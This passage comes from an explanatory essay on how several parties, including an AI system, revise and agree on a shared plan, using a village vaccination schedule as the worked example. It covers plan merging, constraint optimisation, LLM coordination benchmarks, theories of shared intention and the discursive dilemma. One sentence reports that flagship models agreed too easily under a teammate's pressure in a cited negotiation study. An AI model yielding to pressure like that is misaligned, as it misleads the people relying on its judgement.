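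- **Mode:** the user either describes a change in words, which the LLM interprets, or changes the graph directly.
- **Scope:** the change applies to the whole plan or only to a part that the user selects.
- **Level:** the change is a single operation, such as deleting a step, or a compound one, such as splitting a step in two.

If P is the old plan and S the selected part, the two kinds of rewriting are

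whole plan: P′ = planner(P, comment)

one part: P′ = planner(S, comment) ⊕ (P \ S)

Here P \ S is everything outside the selected part, and ⊕ means fitting the new part back into it. The new part must take the same inputs and produce the same outputs as the old one, or it will not fit the rest of the plan. Rewriting the whole plan avoids that problem but could change any step.

### Two sound edits, one unsound plan

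Suppose the officer sends the first draft and the village figures to the other two parties. The three parties have agreed that either recipient may propose any change, and that the officer enters changes to the teams and the order of villages.

The council proposes moving C to days 3–5, still with team 2. It doesn't know about the truck service, so it leaves team 1 in B on days 4 and 5. The depot's AI system proposes giving B to team 2, still on days 4 and 5, because in the first draft team 2 finishes in C before then. The officer accepts both proposals.

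| Version | Team | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council's edit | 1 | A | A | A | B | B |
| | 2 | – | – | C | C | C |
| Depot's edit | 1 | A | A | A | – | – |
| | 2 | C | C | C | B | B |
| Both edits | 1 | A | A | A | – | – |
| | 2 | – | – | C | **B and C** | **B and C** |

Each edit is sound as far as its author knows. The combined plan also accounts for both facts that broke the first draft, since nobody drives to C before day 3 or uses truck 1 after day 3. But it needs team 2 in two villages at once on days 4 and 5. Both parties filled the same two spare days, and each edit works only if the other party leaves those days free.

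Whether anyone notices the conflict depends partly on how the officer writes the plan down. In a table with one cell for each team and day, the two edits visibly conflict. In a list with one line per village, the council changes only the line for C and the depot's system changes only the line for B, so a program that merges documents by comparing lines would accept both edits without a warning.

### The only schedule that works

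Village C needs three days of work, and the road is open only on days 3, 4 and 5. Team 1 could help there on day 3 at most. It would then have to leave with its truck, and the rules forbid leaving before C is finished. Team 2 must therefore spend days 3–5 in C.

That leaves team 1 with days 1–3 and team 2 with days 1 and 2. Village A needs three days, so it goes to team 1, and Village B, which needs two, goes to team 2.

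| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 (truck 1) | A | A | A | – | – |
| Team 2 (truck 2) | B | B | C | C | C |

The teams can't share A or B either. They have five team-days outside C, and A and B need exactly five. Every way of sharing wastes a team-day or makes a team leave a village unfinished. So this is the only schedule that vaccinates all 1,200 people.

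No party could have found the schedule that worked alone, except by luck. Each had a list of schedules that fitted what it knew, but even the shortest list, the depot's, had four, and the depot couldn't tell which one would work.

The two lists together are enough to settle the schedule. On the depot's list, team 1 takes either A or C on days 1–3, and team 2 takes the other one and B, in either order. If the depot's system sends these four schedules to the council, the council can strike out the three that reach C too early, which leaves one. Durfee describes a more general version by Ephrati and Rosenschein, in which agents start with large sets of possible plans and narrow them together, so that none of them commits to a single plan too soon.

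The council's version is closer to the solution than the depot's. It needs only one more edit, moving B to team 2 on days 1 and 2. In the depot's version, B and C have to change places at the same time, because moving either one alone books team 2 twice or leaves it on a closed road. A group that allows only one small edit at a time and rejects any edit that leaves the plan invalid could get stuck on the depot's version.

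### Merging separately made plans

Planning researchers call a step a threat if it would undo a condition that another step relies on. Durfee sets out a way to find threats between separately made plans, adapted from Georgeff's method of 1983. Steps have preconditions and effects, as in STRIPS, and also "during" conditions, which hold only while the step is under way. The procedure is as follows:

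1. Take one step from each plan. If all the conditions and effects of both can hold at the same time, the steps are independent and may overlap.
2. Otherwise, test the two orders. Step *a* may come before step *b* if *b*'s preconditions still hold after *a*, and the same test applies the other way round.
3. If neither step may come first, the two conflict outright.
4. Use these results to mark the situations that the parties must avoid.
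5. Add messages that make one party wait until another has finished.

The fourth step also requires working backwards, because a harmless situation may lead to a harmful one. While two steps are under way, the situation is unsafe if either situation that could follow is unsafe, since nobody controls which step will finish first. Once both have finished, the parties can choose what to start next, so the situation is unsafe only if every choice leads to an unsafe situation.

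Independent steps are removed before this search begins. This reduces the number of possible orders, which grows exponentially with the number of remaining steps. If each party mostly uses its own resources, few steps remain.

In the vaccination case, team 1's work in A can be dropped because it doesn't affect anything team 2 does. That leaves team 2's vaccinations in B and C, which can't overlap but could happen in either order. If C comes first, it occupies days 3–5 and B has to wait until days 6 and 7, which is too late. If B comes first, it occupies days 1 and 2, which gives the schedule derived above. The order therefore depends on the deadline, but a test of preconditions and effects doesn't include dates. For plans with deadlines, Durfee recommends searching for times that don't clash, which turns merging into a constraint problem.

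A merged plan should also restrict the parties no more than necessary. Stuart (1985), in *Synchronization Of Multiagent Plans Using A Temporal Logic Theorem Prover*, followed Georgeff's approach and made this an explicit aim. The officer would then record "team 1 finishes A before the truck's service" rather than "team 1 starts A on day 1". If the schedule has no slack, both wordings have team 1 start on day 1. But if the service were postponed by a day, the looser wording would let team 1 start in A on day 1 or day 2 without another revision.

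Merging happens only after everyone has planned without knowing the others' plans. *Coordinating Planning Activity and Information Flow in a Distributed Planning System* (desJardins and Wolverton, 1999) describes DSIPE, a system for human planners that shows each of them how other people's subplans affect the decision at hand. DSIPE also identifies information that other planners may need and shares it automatically. With a similar view of the other plans, the depot's system could have seen C move onto days 4 and 5 before putting B there.

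### Exchanging unfinished plans

Parties can also exchange outlines while they are still planning. In partial global planning, a method from the 1980s, each problem solver sends selected others a summary of its own plan. It combines the summaries it receives into a picture of what part of the group is doing and adjusts its own work to fit. Durfee and Lesser, in *Using Partial Global Plans to Coordinate Distributed Problem Solvers*, accept that these pictures may be incomplete, out of date or inconsistent with one another, because messages take time and circumstances change. The problem solvers agree on a consistent plan where they can. Otherwise, each acts on its own partial picture, which may still allow satisfactory cooperation.

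An early draft is often more useful than a finished one that arrives later. Durfee's example is a network of sensors that track vehicles across a wide area. An agent can send its neighbour a rough piece of map near their shared boundary, and the neighbour can look for a matching piece or report that none is possible. In the vaccination case, the depot's system could have written "team 2 may have to take over B" before choosing any days, so that the council knew team 2's spare days were in demand.

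The parties also have to choose how much detail to coordinate. Durfee describes two delivery robots whose routes pass through the same door. One robot can always take the long way round, which needs no further messages but wastes time even when the door is free. It can also wait until the other robot has finished its delivery. Or the two can tell each other their exact planned movements, so that one stops just short of the door while the other goes through. This last option is the fastest, but it takes the most work to arrange and leaves the least room for error.

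When plans clash and either party could give way, it makes sense to ask the one with more options to do so. Steeb and Cammarata applied this rule to simulated air traffic, where aircraft reported how flexible they were and the most flexible one changed course. Here, the officer should make the final revision, because the officer can put either team in any village in any order, while the council can't reopen the road and the depot has little freedom with truck 1.

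### Revision as a constraint problem

Distributed constraint optimisation is the most exact of these approaches. In the definition by Fioretto, Pontelli and Yeoh (2016), in *Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems and Applications*, a problem consists of variables, a list of possible values for each one, a set of constraints, and a set of agents. Each variable belongs to one agent, which chooses its value. If σ is a complete set of choices, its total cost is

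F(σ) = f₁(σ) + f₂(σ) + … + fₖ(σ)

where each f is one constraint. A soft constraint returns a number that grows as the plan gets further from what somebody wants. A hard constraint returns 0 if the plan meets it and a special value, ⊥, if it doesn't. Anything added to ⊥ is ⊥, so no amount of satisfied preferences can make up for one broken hard constraint. The agents look for the choices with the lowest total.

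The vaccination plan has one variable per village, whose value is a team and a first day. A has 6 possible values, B has 8 and C has 6, which makes 288 combinations, of which 24 avoid booking a team twice. The council's wish for C to go first could be a soft constraint that adds a penalty of 1 for each day C has to wait. The first draft has a penalty of 0 on that constraint, but its total is ⊥ because the road is closed. The working schedule has a penalty of 2, the lowest of any schedule that works.

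Agents can search for the lowest total penalty without a central planner. In *ADOPT*, Modi, Shen and colleagues (2005) let each agent act without waiting for certainty about the whole, using cautious estimates of the penalties its choices will incur. In an earlier paper, Modi and colleagues state that the same algorithm is guaranteed to find the best solution and that its memory use grows only in proportion to the problem's size.

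Finding the best plan can take a long time because the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large case. In *Asynchronous Algorithms for Approximate Distributed Constraint Optimization with Quality Bounds*, Kiekintveld, Yin and colleagues (2010) therefore work on faster methods that may miss the best plan but limit how far they fall short. One such method looks for a plan that no group of agents up to a certain size could improve by changing their choices together. The depot's version of the schedule shows why group size matters. If different agents controlled B and C, neither could repair it alone, but the two could together.

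The classical model also leaves out much of what makes a group of agents a collective. Fioretto and colleagues note that it assumes full knowledge, a fixed problem and agents that all optimize the same total. In this model, the depot could not refuse a schedule to protect its own interests and could only add a cost to the total.

LLMs can discuss a loosely described problem that classical coordination algorithms could not process, but they are not guaranteed to agree. In *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination*, Rachmut, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had LLM agents solve puzzles by exchanging messages with their neighbours. In one puzzle, neighbours in a network had to choose different colours, much as villages that share a truck need different days. Some agents received only the task, and others also received part or all of a classical algorithm written as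 instructions.

Partial instructions consistently worked better than no instructions. Instructions based on a simple local rule, by which an agent commits once its higher-priority neighbours have chosen, helped more reliably than those based on an exhaustive search. Llama agents often gained from guidance, while Qwen agents hardly responded to it. These results favour giving LLM agents that revise a plan together a short protocol for who goes first and how to break ties, and leaving the rest to their judgement.

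### What the parties reveal and when they can stop

The methods demand different amounts of disclosure and promise different things in return:

| Method | What each party reveals | When the exchange ends |
|---|---|---|
| Merging finished plans | Steps that may affect others, with their conditions and effects | Once the parties have tested every relevant pair, though some pairs may have no safe order |
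| Partial global planning | Summaries of its own plan | Possibly without full agreement |
| Constraint optimisation with ADOPT | Its current choices and estimates of their cost | With the best plan, but perhaps only after a very long time |

Zou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CalBench*, measured both disclosure and success. Five LLM agents each managed a private calendar with 16 time slots, and together they had to schedule five three-person meetings, one at a time. The agents could send messages, but each entered meetings in its own calendar independently. A meeting counted only if all three participants chose the same slot and every meeting already scheduled still had matching slots in its participants' calendars.

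Although every task had a solution, the seven models scheduled only 77–93% of their meetings when every calendar change carried the same penalty, and 77–84% when some changes carried larger penalties than others.

Revealing more calendar information did not reliably produce better schedules. With equal costs, DeepSeek V4 Pro caused the least unnecessary disruption but revealed the most about its calendar. With unequal costs, Llama 4 Maverick revealed the least and caused the least disruption, although that measure excludes the 23% of its meetings that failed. Because the teams mixed different models, each model's scores depend partly on its teammates. Sending more messages did not predict lower costs either.

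But when agents kept quiet to protect their users' privacy, the others did not learn which changes would be difficult, and the burden fell unfairly. An agent needed to say only when its user was busy and how hard it would be to move the appointment, not why the user was busy. Likewise, the depot should say when the service is due and how much disruption a postponement would cause.

Meeting planners also have to decide how much to reveal at once. They can propose one time after another, or everyone can send a full list of free times at the start. Durfee observes that people usually do something in between, offering several options in each message. The depot's four schedules are an offer of this kind. They would save several rounds of messages but also let the council infer that truck 1 is never free after day 3.

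Without some rule, revision may never end. Suppose the council and the depot's system each replace the current schedule with their own version whenever they see a fault. The depot's system finds truck 1 in use on day 4 and restores its version, then the council finds team 2 on a closed road and restores its own. Each replacement is sound as far as its author knows, so neither has a reason to stop.

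Durfee's protocol ranks the parties by priority. The first party sends its plan to the rest, who adapt their own plans to fit without breaking any agreement with parties ranked above them. The next party then does the same. If conflicts are easier to settle in more detail, the group moves down a level of detail and starts again. The protocol is certain to end if there are finitely many levels and no party can return to a plan it has abandoned.

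A simpler guarantee is enough for a small schedule. If a rejected schedule stays rejected, each rejection rules out at least one of the 24, so within 24 rounds the parties either accept one or find that none is acceptable. Giving reasons for a rejection makes this much faster. "No team in C before day 3" rules out 14 schedules at once, and "no truck 1 after day 3" rules out 9 of the remaining 10. The guarantee holds only while the facts stay the same.

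### Rewriting one part or the whole

The AMBIPOM experiments in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* compared targeted revision with a complete rewrite. The researchers took 200 correct plans and damaged them in known ways, for instance by removing a step, to produce 1,150 broken ones. Each came with an instruction describing how to undo the damage. An LLM then repaired the plan in one of four ways: it rewrote the whole plan, rewrote the damaged part without seeing the rest, rewrote that part with the whole plan in view, or wrote a sequence of small edits for a program to apply.

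The researchers also carried out the repaired versions of 250 plans for solving school mathematics problems. The table gives the share that produced the right answer.

| Repair needed | Whole plan rewritten | Part rewritten | Part rewritten, whole plan visible | Sequence of edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a step | 86% | 13% | 38% | 27% |
| Change a step's description | 86% | 90% | 88% | 91% |
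| Give a step to another agent | 86% | 80% | 72% | 86% |
| Merge consecutive steps | 86% | 86% | 90% | 37% |
| Merge parallel steps | 76% | 2% | 40% | 17% |
| **Average** | **84%** | **55%** | **66%** | **55%** |

These figures leave out repairs that the program could not apply. This raises the success rate for the sequences of edits, 53 of which contained an invalid operation. If those 53 count as failures, only about 44% of the sequences led to a right answer.

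Small edits and targeted rewriting did about as well as a complete rewrite when the repair changed only the text of a step. They did far worse when the repair added a step or merged parallel ones, because such changes also affect how other steps connect. In a sequence of edits, an early mistake also carried over into everything after it. Letting the LLM change the connections at the edge of the selected part did not help, and accuracy fell to 19% when it could not see the rest of the plan.

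Targeted revision preserved other people's work better than complete rewriting did. Targeted rewriting and sequences of edits both left every step outside the damaged part unchanged, while complete rewriting altered up to 2.7% of those steps on average, depending on the repair. That matters little in a plan of half a dozen steps, but in a plan of a hundred it could mean two or three unrequested changes, each to a step that some party may already have approved.

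The planner in these experiments was GPT-4o, an old model by 2026, and the instructions were more precise than most people's comments. The researchers therefore added a test on 51 plans that GPT-3.5 Turbo had got wrong alone, with the newer GPT-5.4 standing in for the user. Rewriting the whole plan repaired 20 of them, and targeted rewriting repaired 1. The faults were often spread across the plan, so there was no single right part to select. Better planners need fewer repairs. GPT-5-mini, for example, produced 5 faulty plans out of 200.

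In one study, 13 employees of a research laboratory, all frequent users of LLMs, each corrected eight faulty plans. For four plans, they could comment on the whole plan and edit steps by hand. For the other four, they could also comment on a selected part and merge or split steps, with the LLM's help if they wanted it. The extra tools made structural editing feel less demanding, but people got 71% of answers right without them and 63% with them. The difference was only four tasks out of 52 in each condition.

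Most participants mixed the methods, using comments for large changes and manual edits for details. One compared a complete rewrite to rolling dice and worried that it would "blow up" the plan. Participants told the LLM what to do in 169 of their 178 comments and described what was wrong in only 9. Instructions alone suit a single user who knows the answer, but in a collective, an instruction without a reason has the same weakness as an unexplained edit.

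The participants also checked less as the sessions went on. Early in a session they recalculated numbers and inspected intermediate results, but later they tended to accept whatever looked plausible. Meanwhile, they came to trust the LLM's help with merging and splitting. The sessions lasted 70 to 171 minutes, and the researchers attribute the decline in checking to fatigue. They conclude that verifying changes to a plan and fitting them together is now harder than writing them.

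All of this concerns one user, who could accept any rewrite without asking anyone else. When several parties own parts of a plan, a complete rewrite is more likely to be coherent, but it may discard changes that others had good reasons to make. This conflict eases if the parties focus on preserving the reasons for their edits rather than the edits themselves. The working schedule keeps only part of the depot's edit, leaving B with team 2 but moving it from days 4 and 5 to days 1 and 2. This still works for the depot, which only needs truck 1 to be in the workshop on time. Whoever rewrites the plan can therefore move any step, as long as they leave the list of hard constraints unchanged.

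How much of a draft to rewrite depends on the change. A corrected headcount or a clearer description needs only a small edit. If a change adds a step or moves a shared truck, one party should redraft the whole schedule from the full list of constraints and show the others which lines changed.

### Working rules for shared revision

Every version of the plan should have a number, and every edit should name the version it changes. If the plan has changed since that version, whoever made the edit has to redo it on the current one. Under this rule, the depot's system would have had to fit B into the council's schedule, where team 2 is busy on days 4 and 5 and free on days 1 and 2, and it would have found the solution at once.

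Each edit should come with a note giving the condition it protects and whether that condition is hard or soft, as in "C not before day 3, road closed, hard". Zou and colleagues' agents likewise had to justify every appointment they moved. The note can leave out private details, but it must include enough detail for someone else to find another way to meet the condition. It may also help if anyone later asks who was responsible for a change.

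After every merge, the verifiers should test the whole plan, including the parts that nobody changed, because neither edit alone contained the clash over team 2. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* suggests showing users how a change will connect to the remaining steps before they accept it, and automatically warning them about steps that have lost their connections. Programs don't tire of these checks as people do, so the parties can save their attention for the lines that changed and renew their approval only for changes that affect them.

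Finally, the parties should agree on a stopping rule before they start. Rejected schedules stay rejected unless the facts change, and after a set number of rounds one party (here the officer) makes the last revision. If no schedule is left, further drafting is pointless until somebody loosens a hard constraint.

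## Agreeing on one plan while members still disagree

The three parties have revised their plan into one schedule that fits every fact they know, with team 1 in A and team 2 in B and then C. They may still disagree about whether it will work. It will work only if the road to C opens on day 3, as the council expects, and truck 2, which now works all five days, keeps its vaccine cold throughout.

To agree on a plan, each party has to commit to doing its part and to warning the others if it cannot. The parties don't need to have the same reasons or know every detail. Three accounts of acting together, one from philosophy and two from AI research, differ on what else the parties need.

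### Three accounts of acting together

The philosopher Michael Bratman described "shared cooperative activity" in 1992. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, lists its features as mutual responsiveness, commitment to the joint activity and commitment to mutual support. In a later restatement, Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, builds shared intention out of ordinary individual plans. Someone who plans to visit a sister in Boston has to find a way to get there and can't also fly to Paris that day, but can leave the trip from the airport until later. Several people share an intention if five conditions hold. In the vaccination case, these are:

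1. Each party intends that they vaccinate the villages together.
2. Each intends this to happen partly through the others' intentions. This excludes force, as when one traveller gets the other to Boston in the trunk of a car.
3. Each intends that their subplans mesh, so that all of them can be carried out together, and that the parties respond to one another along the way.
4. Each will keep its intention as long as the others keep theirs, other things being equal.
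5. All of this is largely out in the open.

Bratman claims only that these conditions are sufficient for a shared intention, so other arrangements might also produce one. The conditions allow for a lot of disagreement. The third requires the parties to intend that their subplans mesh, but the subplans need not mesh yet. When the council and the depot's AI system both filled team 2's spare days, they could still have shared an intention, provided that both wanted to resolve the clash. The parties can also have different reasons for taking part, and they need not even have obligations to each other. Bratman imagines a string quartet of Ayn Rand readers who insist that they have no such obligations and still play well together.

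One objection is that the officer can't intend that "we" vaccinate the villages if the depot is free to refuse. Bratman answers that the officer can intend this without controlling the depot, if the officer can reasonably expect the depot to continue as long as the others do.

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's theory of joint intention is stricter. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, illustrate it with two drivers, one leading the other until the second knows the way home. Each intends to do its part as long as the other does, and both know this. But if the second driver stops with engine trouble, the first may conclude that the second now knows the way, and drive on. Even two considerate drivers may each fear that the other will misread a stop. Levesque and colleagues therefore define a joint commitment to a goal p, held for a reason q, as

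JPG(p) = MB(not p) ∧ MG(p) ∧ [WMG(p) until MB(p) or MB(never p) or MB(not q)]

MB stands for mutual belief, which means that both agents believe something, both believe that the other believes it, and so on without end. MG(p) means they mutually believe that both want p to come true. WMG(p) is a weaker version that also allows for an agent who has discovered that p is already true or impossible and wants to make this known. The agents' joint commitment ends only when both mutually believe that p is true, that p is impossible, or that the condition q no longer holds. A joint intention is the agents' joint commitment to carry out an action while mutually believing throughout that they are doing it.

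If the council suspects that the depot will withdraw truck 2 for another customer, this definition rules out a joint commitment, even if the depot is sincere. For Bratman, it is enough that the parties can trust one another "to some extent".

The third account, SharedPlans, deals most directly with divided knowledge. Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, describe Kate and Dan making dinner. Kate makes the appetizer, Dan makes lasagna, and they make dessert together. Neither needs to know the other's recipe in detail, but they must not both need the same pan at once. They do both have to know how they will make the dessert. A group has a collaborative plan when its members:

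- mutually believe in a way of doing the job, which may still be incomplete
- each intend that the group do the job and that the others succeed in their parts
- have individual or shared plans for those parts.

No member has to know every step of the plan. Grosz and Kraus distinguish intending *to* do something, which is possible only for one's own actions, from intending *that* something happen. The council can't intend to drive truck 2, but it can intend that truck 2 reach C, and so avoid scheduling roadworks for day 3. A member can also drop out of a SharedPlan, and whether it has to explain why depends on its other intentions.

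All three accounts allow members to have different motives and incomplete knowledge, but they leave less room for a member who firmly believes the plan will fail. Levesque and colleagues assume that a rational agent gives up a goal it believes impossible. Grosz and Kraus require the members of a complete SharedPlan to believe that everyone can do their part, although they concede that a sufficiently high estimate of success would be more realistic than full belief. An outvoted party may still lend its truck to a plan it expects to fail, but it then acts more like a hired contractor than a partner.

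### What an AI system can meet in function

These accounts describe intentions and beliefs, which an AI system may not have in the human sense. But Bratman identifies a shared intention by what it does, such as coordinating action and framing negotiations. Grosz and Kraus wrote their definitions as a specification for designing agents, and report that Nick Jennings built a version of joint intention into software for managing electricity transportation. The depot's system would function as required if it kept truck 1 booked for days 1–3, refused conflicting bookings and looked for a replacement if the truck broke down.

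A system based on an LLM may not remember an agreement from one session to the next unless its developers store the agreement somewhere. And no system or person can check the endless levels of mutual belief (I believe that you believe that I believe, and so on). A shared record that every party has confirmed is a practical substitute for both the memory and the check. But the record won't help if the system agreed too easily, as the flagship models did under pressure from a teammate in Wu and colleagues' negotiations.

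Some philosophers would say that none of this amounts to intention. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, describes Velasquez's view that only conscious minds literally have intentions and that other things only act as if they have them. Fourie also cites Barandiaran and Almendros, who conclude that current LLMs are not agents, because an agent has to maintain itself and set its own norms for survival. If these philosophers are right, the depot's system cannot share an intention with the officer. The officer can still make plans that depend on the system if it reliably does what a partner would do. Its lack of a mind would matter more when someone has to be held responsible for a broken promise.

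### When the parts pass and the whole fails

A collective also needs a way to settle disagreements. Grosz and Kraus require a group to agree in advance on how it will choose its methods and assign tasks, but they leave the choice of procedure open. Majority voting is an obvious candidate. Suppose that the parties vote on three questions, and that each believes the plan should go ahead only if both conditions hold:

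| | Will the road to C open in time? | Will truck 2's refrigeration last five days? | Go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health officer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Village council | Yes | No | No |
| Depot's AI system | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each party is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Different majorities accept the two premises, and only the officer accepts both.

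Legal scholars noticed this pattern in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call the general problem the "discursive dilemma". They give a more extreme example in which three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. The workers have agreed to do so only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different condition and so opposes the sacrifice, yet all three conditions pass by two votes to one.

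The problem is fairly common even with two premises. If three members each answer the two premises at random, 6 of the 64 possible combinations, or about 9%, produce it. In larger groups that answer this way, the share rises towards 25%.

### The impossibility theorem

A different voting rule might seem to solve the problem, but List and Pettit proved that a large class of rules fails. They assume that each member's judgments meet three standards, which List and Pettit define as follows:

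- **Completeness:** for every question, the member accepts either the statement or its negation.
- **Consistency:** the member never accepts both.
- **Deductive closure:** the member accepts whatever follows from the statements it accepts, if the group is voting on it.

The theorem is that no procedure can guarantee group judgments that meet all three standards if it also satisfies three conditions:

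- **Universal domain:** the procedure works for every possible combination of members' judgments that meet the standards.
- **Anonymity:** every member counts equally, so it doesn't matter who holds which view.
- **Systematicity:** the group's answer to a question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.

It applies to any group of at least two members that judges two independent statements, their conjunction ("both are true") and its negation.

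The table above contains most of a proof. Here, "go ahead" means "both conditions hold". Under anonymity and systematicity, whether the group accepts a statement can depend only on how many members support it. "The road will open", "the refrigeration will last" and "do not go ahead" have two supporters each, so the group must accept all three or none. Accepting all three is inconsistent. If the group accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "go ahead", and deductive closure then requires it to accept "the road will open", which contradicts its accepting none of the three.

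The argument extends to any larger odd number of members if they are added in pairs, one who accepts both premises and one who rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three statements, so their support stays equal. If half the members of an even-sized group support going ahead and half oppose it, the rule must accept both answers or neither.

Changing the threshold of two votes out of three doesn't avoid the result, because the proof doesn't rely on it. But the proof does require yes-or-no answers. Suppose the members give probabilities instead. The officer gives each condition a 90% chance, the council gives the road 90% and the refrigeration 40%, and the depot's system gives the road 40% and the refrigeration 90%. If all three treat the conditions as independent, the chance that both hold is 81% for the officer and 36% for each of the others. The averages are 73% for each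 condition and 51% for both together, which are consistent with one another. The parties still have to decide whether 51% is good enough.

### Choosing a decision rule

Every workable rule gives up at least one condition of the theorem or one standard for the group's judgments. With the votes in the table, four common rules give three different results:

| Rule | Result | What the group gives up |
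|---|---|---|
| Vote on the premises and derive the decision | Go ahead | Systematicity |
| Vote only on the whole plan | Do not go ahead | Completeness, because it takes no view on the premises |
| Let the party responsible for each premise decide it | Go ahead | Anonymity and systematicity |
| Require everyone's consent | No agreement | Completeness |

Voting on premises gives the group reasons it can state, but it overrides the two parties who expect the plan to fail. It also lets members gain by voting against what they believe. The council believes the road will open, but it can get the outcome it wants by voting "no", because the premise then fails by two votes to one.

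Voting only on the whole plan removes that incentive when there is one plan to accept or reject. List and Pettit (2004), in a second paper titled *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, cite May's theorem that majority voting is the only rule for choosing between two options that satisfies a set of attractive minimal conditions. With three or more plans, one majority can prefer X to Y, another Y to Z, and another Z to X. A vote on the whole plan also leaves no agreed reason for the result. If this plan fails by two votes to one, the officer can't tell from the result whether to improve the road or the refrigeration.

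Letting the party that knows most about a premise decide it makes the best use of each party's knowledge. In the example, the council is confident about its road and the depot's system is confident about its truck, and each has doubts only about the other's subject. If that confidence is justified, the chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, compared with 51% from averaging. The rule gives consistent results as long as no two parties decide questions whose answers can contradict each other. But nobody can overrule a mistaken or dishonest expert, so the others should at least be able to see the expert's evidence.

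Requiring every member's consent protects the right to refuse most strongly. If each member's positions are consistent, a group that accepts only what every member accepts will be consistent too, but it may be unable to decide. Somebody then has to set a default, and if the default is to cancel the campaign, a party that wants to cancel can get its way by withholding consent.

Discussion can make the choice of rule less important without producing unanimity. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) showed that the dilemma disappears if members can be lined up so that, on every question, all those who say "yes" stand on one side of those who say "no". The three parties cannot be lined up this way. If the council showed the depot's system a repair schedule that changed the system's answer about the road, they could be, and the majority on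 every question would favour going ahead, even though the council would still doubt the refrigeration.

The parties can also agree on part of the plan and decide the rest later. The work in A and B doesn't depend on the road to C, and truck 2's refrigeration has to last only two days for B. If nobody doubts that it will last that long, all three parties can agree to the work in A and B, which covers 750 of the 1,200 people. At the same time, they can agree to decide about C on the evening of day 2, when they should know more about the road and the refrigeration.

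The roles agreed before drafting combine two of these rules for the questions that remain. Each premise is for one party to decide, and each party must consent to its own actions. The council's doubt about the refrigeration doesn't give it a veto, but is a good reason to ask for a temperature reading every evening.

### How consistency can turn a group into an agent

A group with a purpose seldom makes all its decisions at once. List and Pettit describe a political party that promises tax cuts in January and more defence spending in June. In September, it has to decide whether to cut spending elsewhere. Its earlier promises affect that decision, whatever its members now prefer.

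The same happens if the three parties vote on successive days. On Monday they accept that the road will open, and on Tuesday that the refrigeration will last. On Wednesday two of them want to stop, but the group's earlier votes imply that it should go ahead. The group can either follow the majority and contradict those votes, so that outsiders can't rely on what it has told them, or follow the votes and adopt a view that most of its members reject.

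The order of votes then matters too. If the parties vote first on going ahead, they decide against it. If they next accept that the road will open, the group must conclude, to stay consistent, that the refrigeration will fail, even though the officer and the depot's system, which has the best information about the truck, both believe it won't. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore influence what the group officially believes.

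List and Pettit conclude that a group which reasons from its own record begins to be an agent in its own right. Their 2011 book *Group Agency*, quoted in Dai's *Beyond Personhood* (2024), defines an agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that specify how it requires things to be, and the capacity to act when the two don't match. A group with a consistent set of judgments, a goal and a way to act on both fits this definition. Its judgments don't just summarize its members' views, since the group may have to reject what most of them believe on a particular question. Fourie explains that List regards such agency as real because social science could not otherwise explain what firms, courts and states do. Velasquez disagrees, arguing that actions always originate in the members.

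If List and Pettit are right, three parties that set out to plan without merging might become one agent simply by being consistent. But their definition of an agent is undemanding, and their standard example is a simple robot. A firm can be an agent in this sense while its employees remain agents who can resign. The collective would still lack much of what makes a unified agent, since no single system would hold the goal, make the plan and drive the trucks. The practical danger is that members will act on the group's recorded judgments after most members have stopped believing them.

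Limiting the plan's scope and duration reduces this danger. The parties can treat their judgments about the road and truck 2 as binding for these five days only. Levesque and colleagues' definition allows this, since the reason q can include an expiry date or a condition that ends the commitment if the parties reach a disagreement they can't resolve. The parties will then have to settle some of the same questions again for next month's campaign, but keeping the evidence, such as repair dates and temperature readings, would save much of that work without binding anyone to old judgments.

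A veto gives members more direct protection, because the group can't move a truck without the depot's consent. It also means the group may accept both premises and still not act. In that case, the parties should record that the depot refused, rather than rewrite the group's view of the road to make the outcome look consistent.

Being able to leave a joint plan is useful only to a party that has an acceptable alternative. The depot can withdraw its trucks and rent them to someone else, but the council may have no other way to get village C vaccinated. An AI system's veto can be just as useless if its developer has instructed it to accept whatever the majority decides.

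## Changing the plan once work has begun

The parties agree on the schedule and both teams set out. On day 3, one of team 1's three nurses is ill. The other two vaccinate 100 people instead of 150, so 50 people in village A are still waiting that evening. Truck 1 is due in the workshop the next morning.

The schedule is much harder to change now than before day 1. With B finished and team 2 in C, most alternatives are no longer possible. Other people have also acted on the plan. The workshop has kept days 4 and 5 free for truck 1, and the council may have told families in C when to come. The parties have only one evening to decide.

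### The duty to tell the others

Levesque and colleagues describe how the theory of joint intention applies to a member who privately concludes that the shared goal is impossible. The member gives up the goal but takes on a commitment to make the discovery known, and keeps it until all the members know and know that the others know. A member who discovers that the group has already reached its goal takes on the same commitment.

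In *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language*, Smith and Cohen extend the duty to goals that no longer have a reason behind them. If the manufacturer recalled the vaccine, for example, the teams could still drive to the villages, but the officer would have to tell the council and the depot that there was no longer any reason to go.

Because of this duty, members can keep working without constantly checking on one another. Levesque and colleagues argue that it is rational to carry on even when you suspect your partner is about to call the job off. Your partner will tell you if you are wasting your time, and the joint work would collapse if everyone stopped at the first doubt.

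Strictly, the duty applies to the shared goal and not to each member's part in it, but in a plan without slack, one failed part is enough to make the goal unachievable. It also makes sense for a party to warn the others as soon as its part is in doubt. The officer might still have found a substitute nurse on the morning of day 3, but by the evening it was too late.

### When a member goes silent

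Suppose team 1 tells nobody about the 50 people and drives back on the evening of day 3, as agreed. The depot's AI system observes only truck 1's return time, so it would probably take the punctual return as a sign that all was well.

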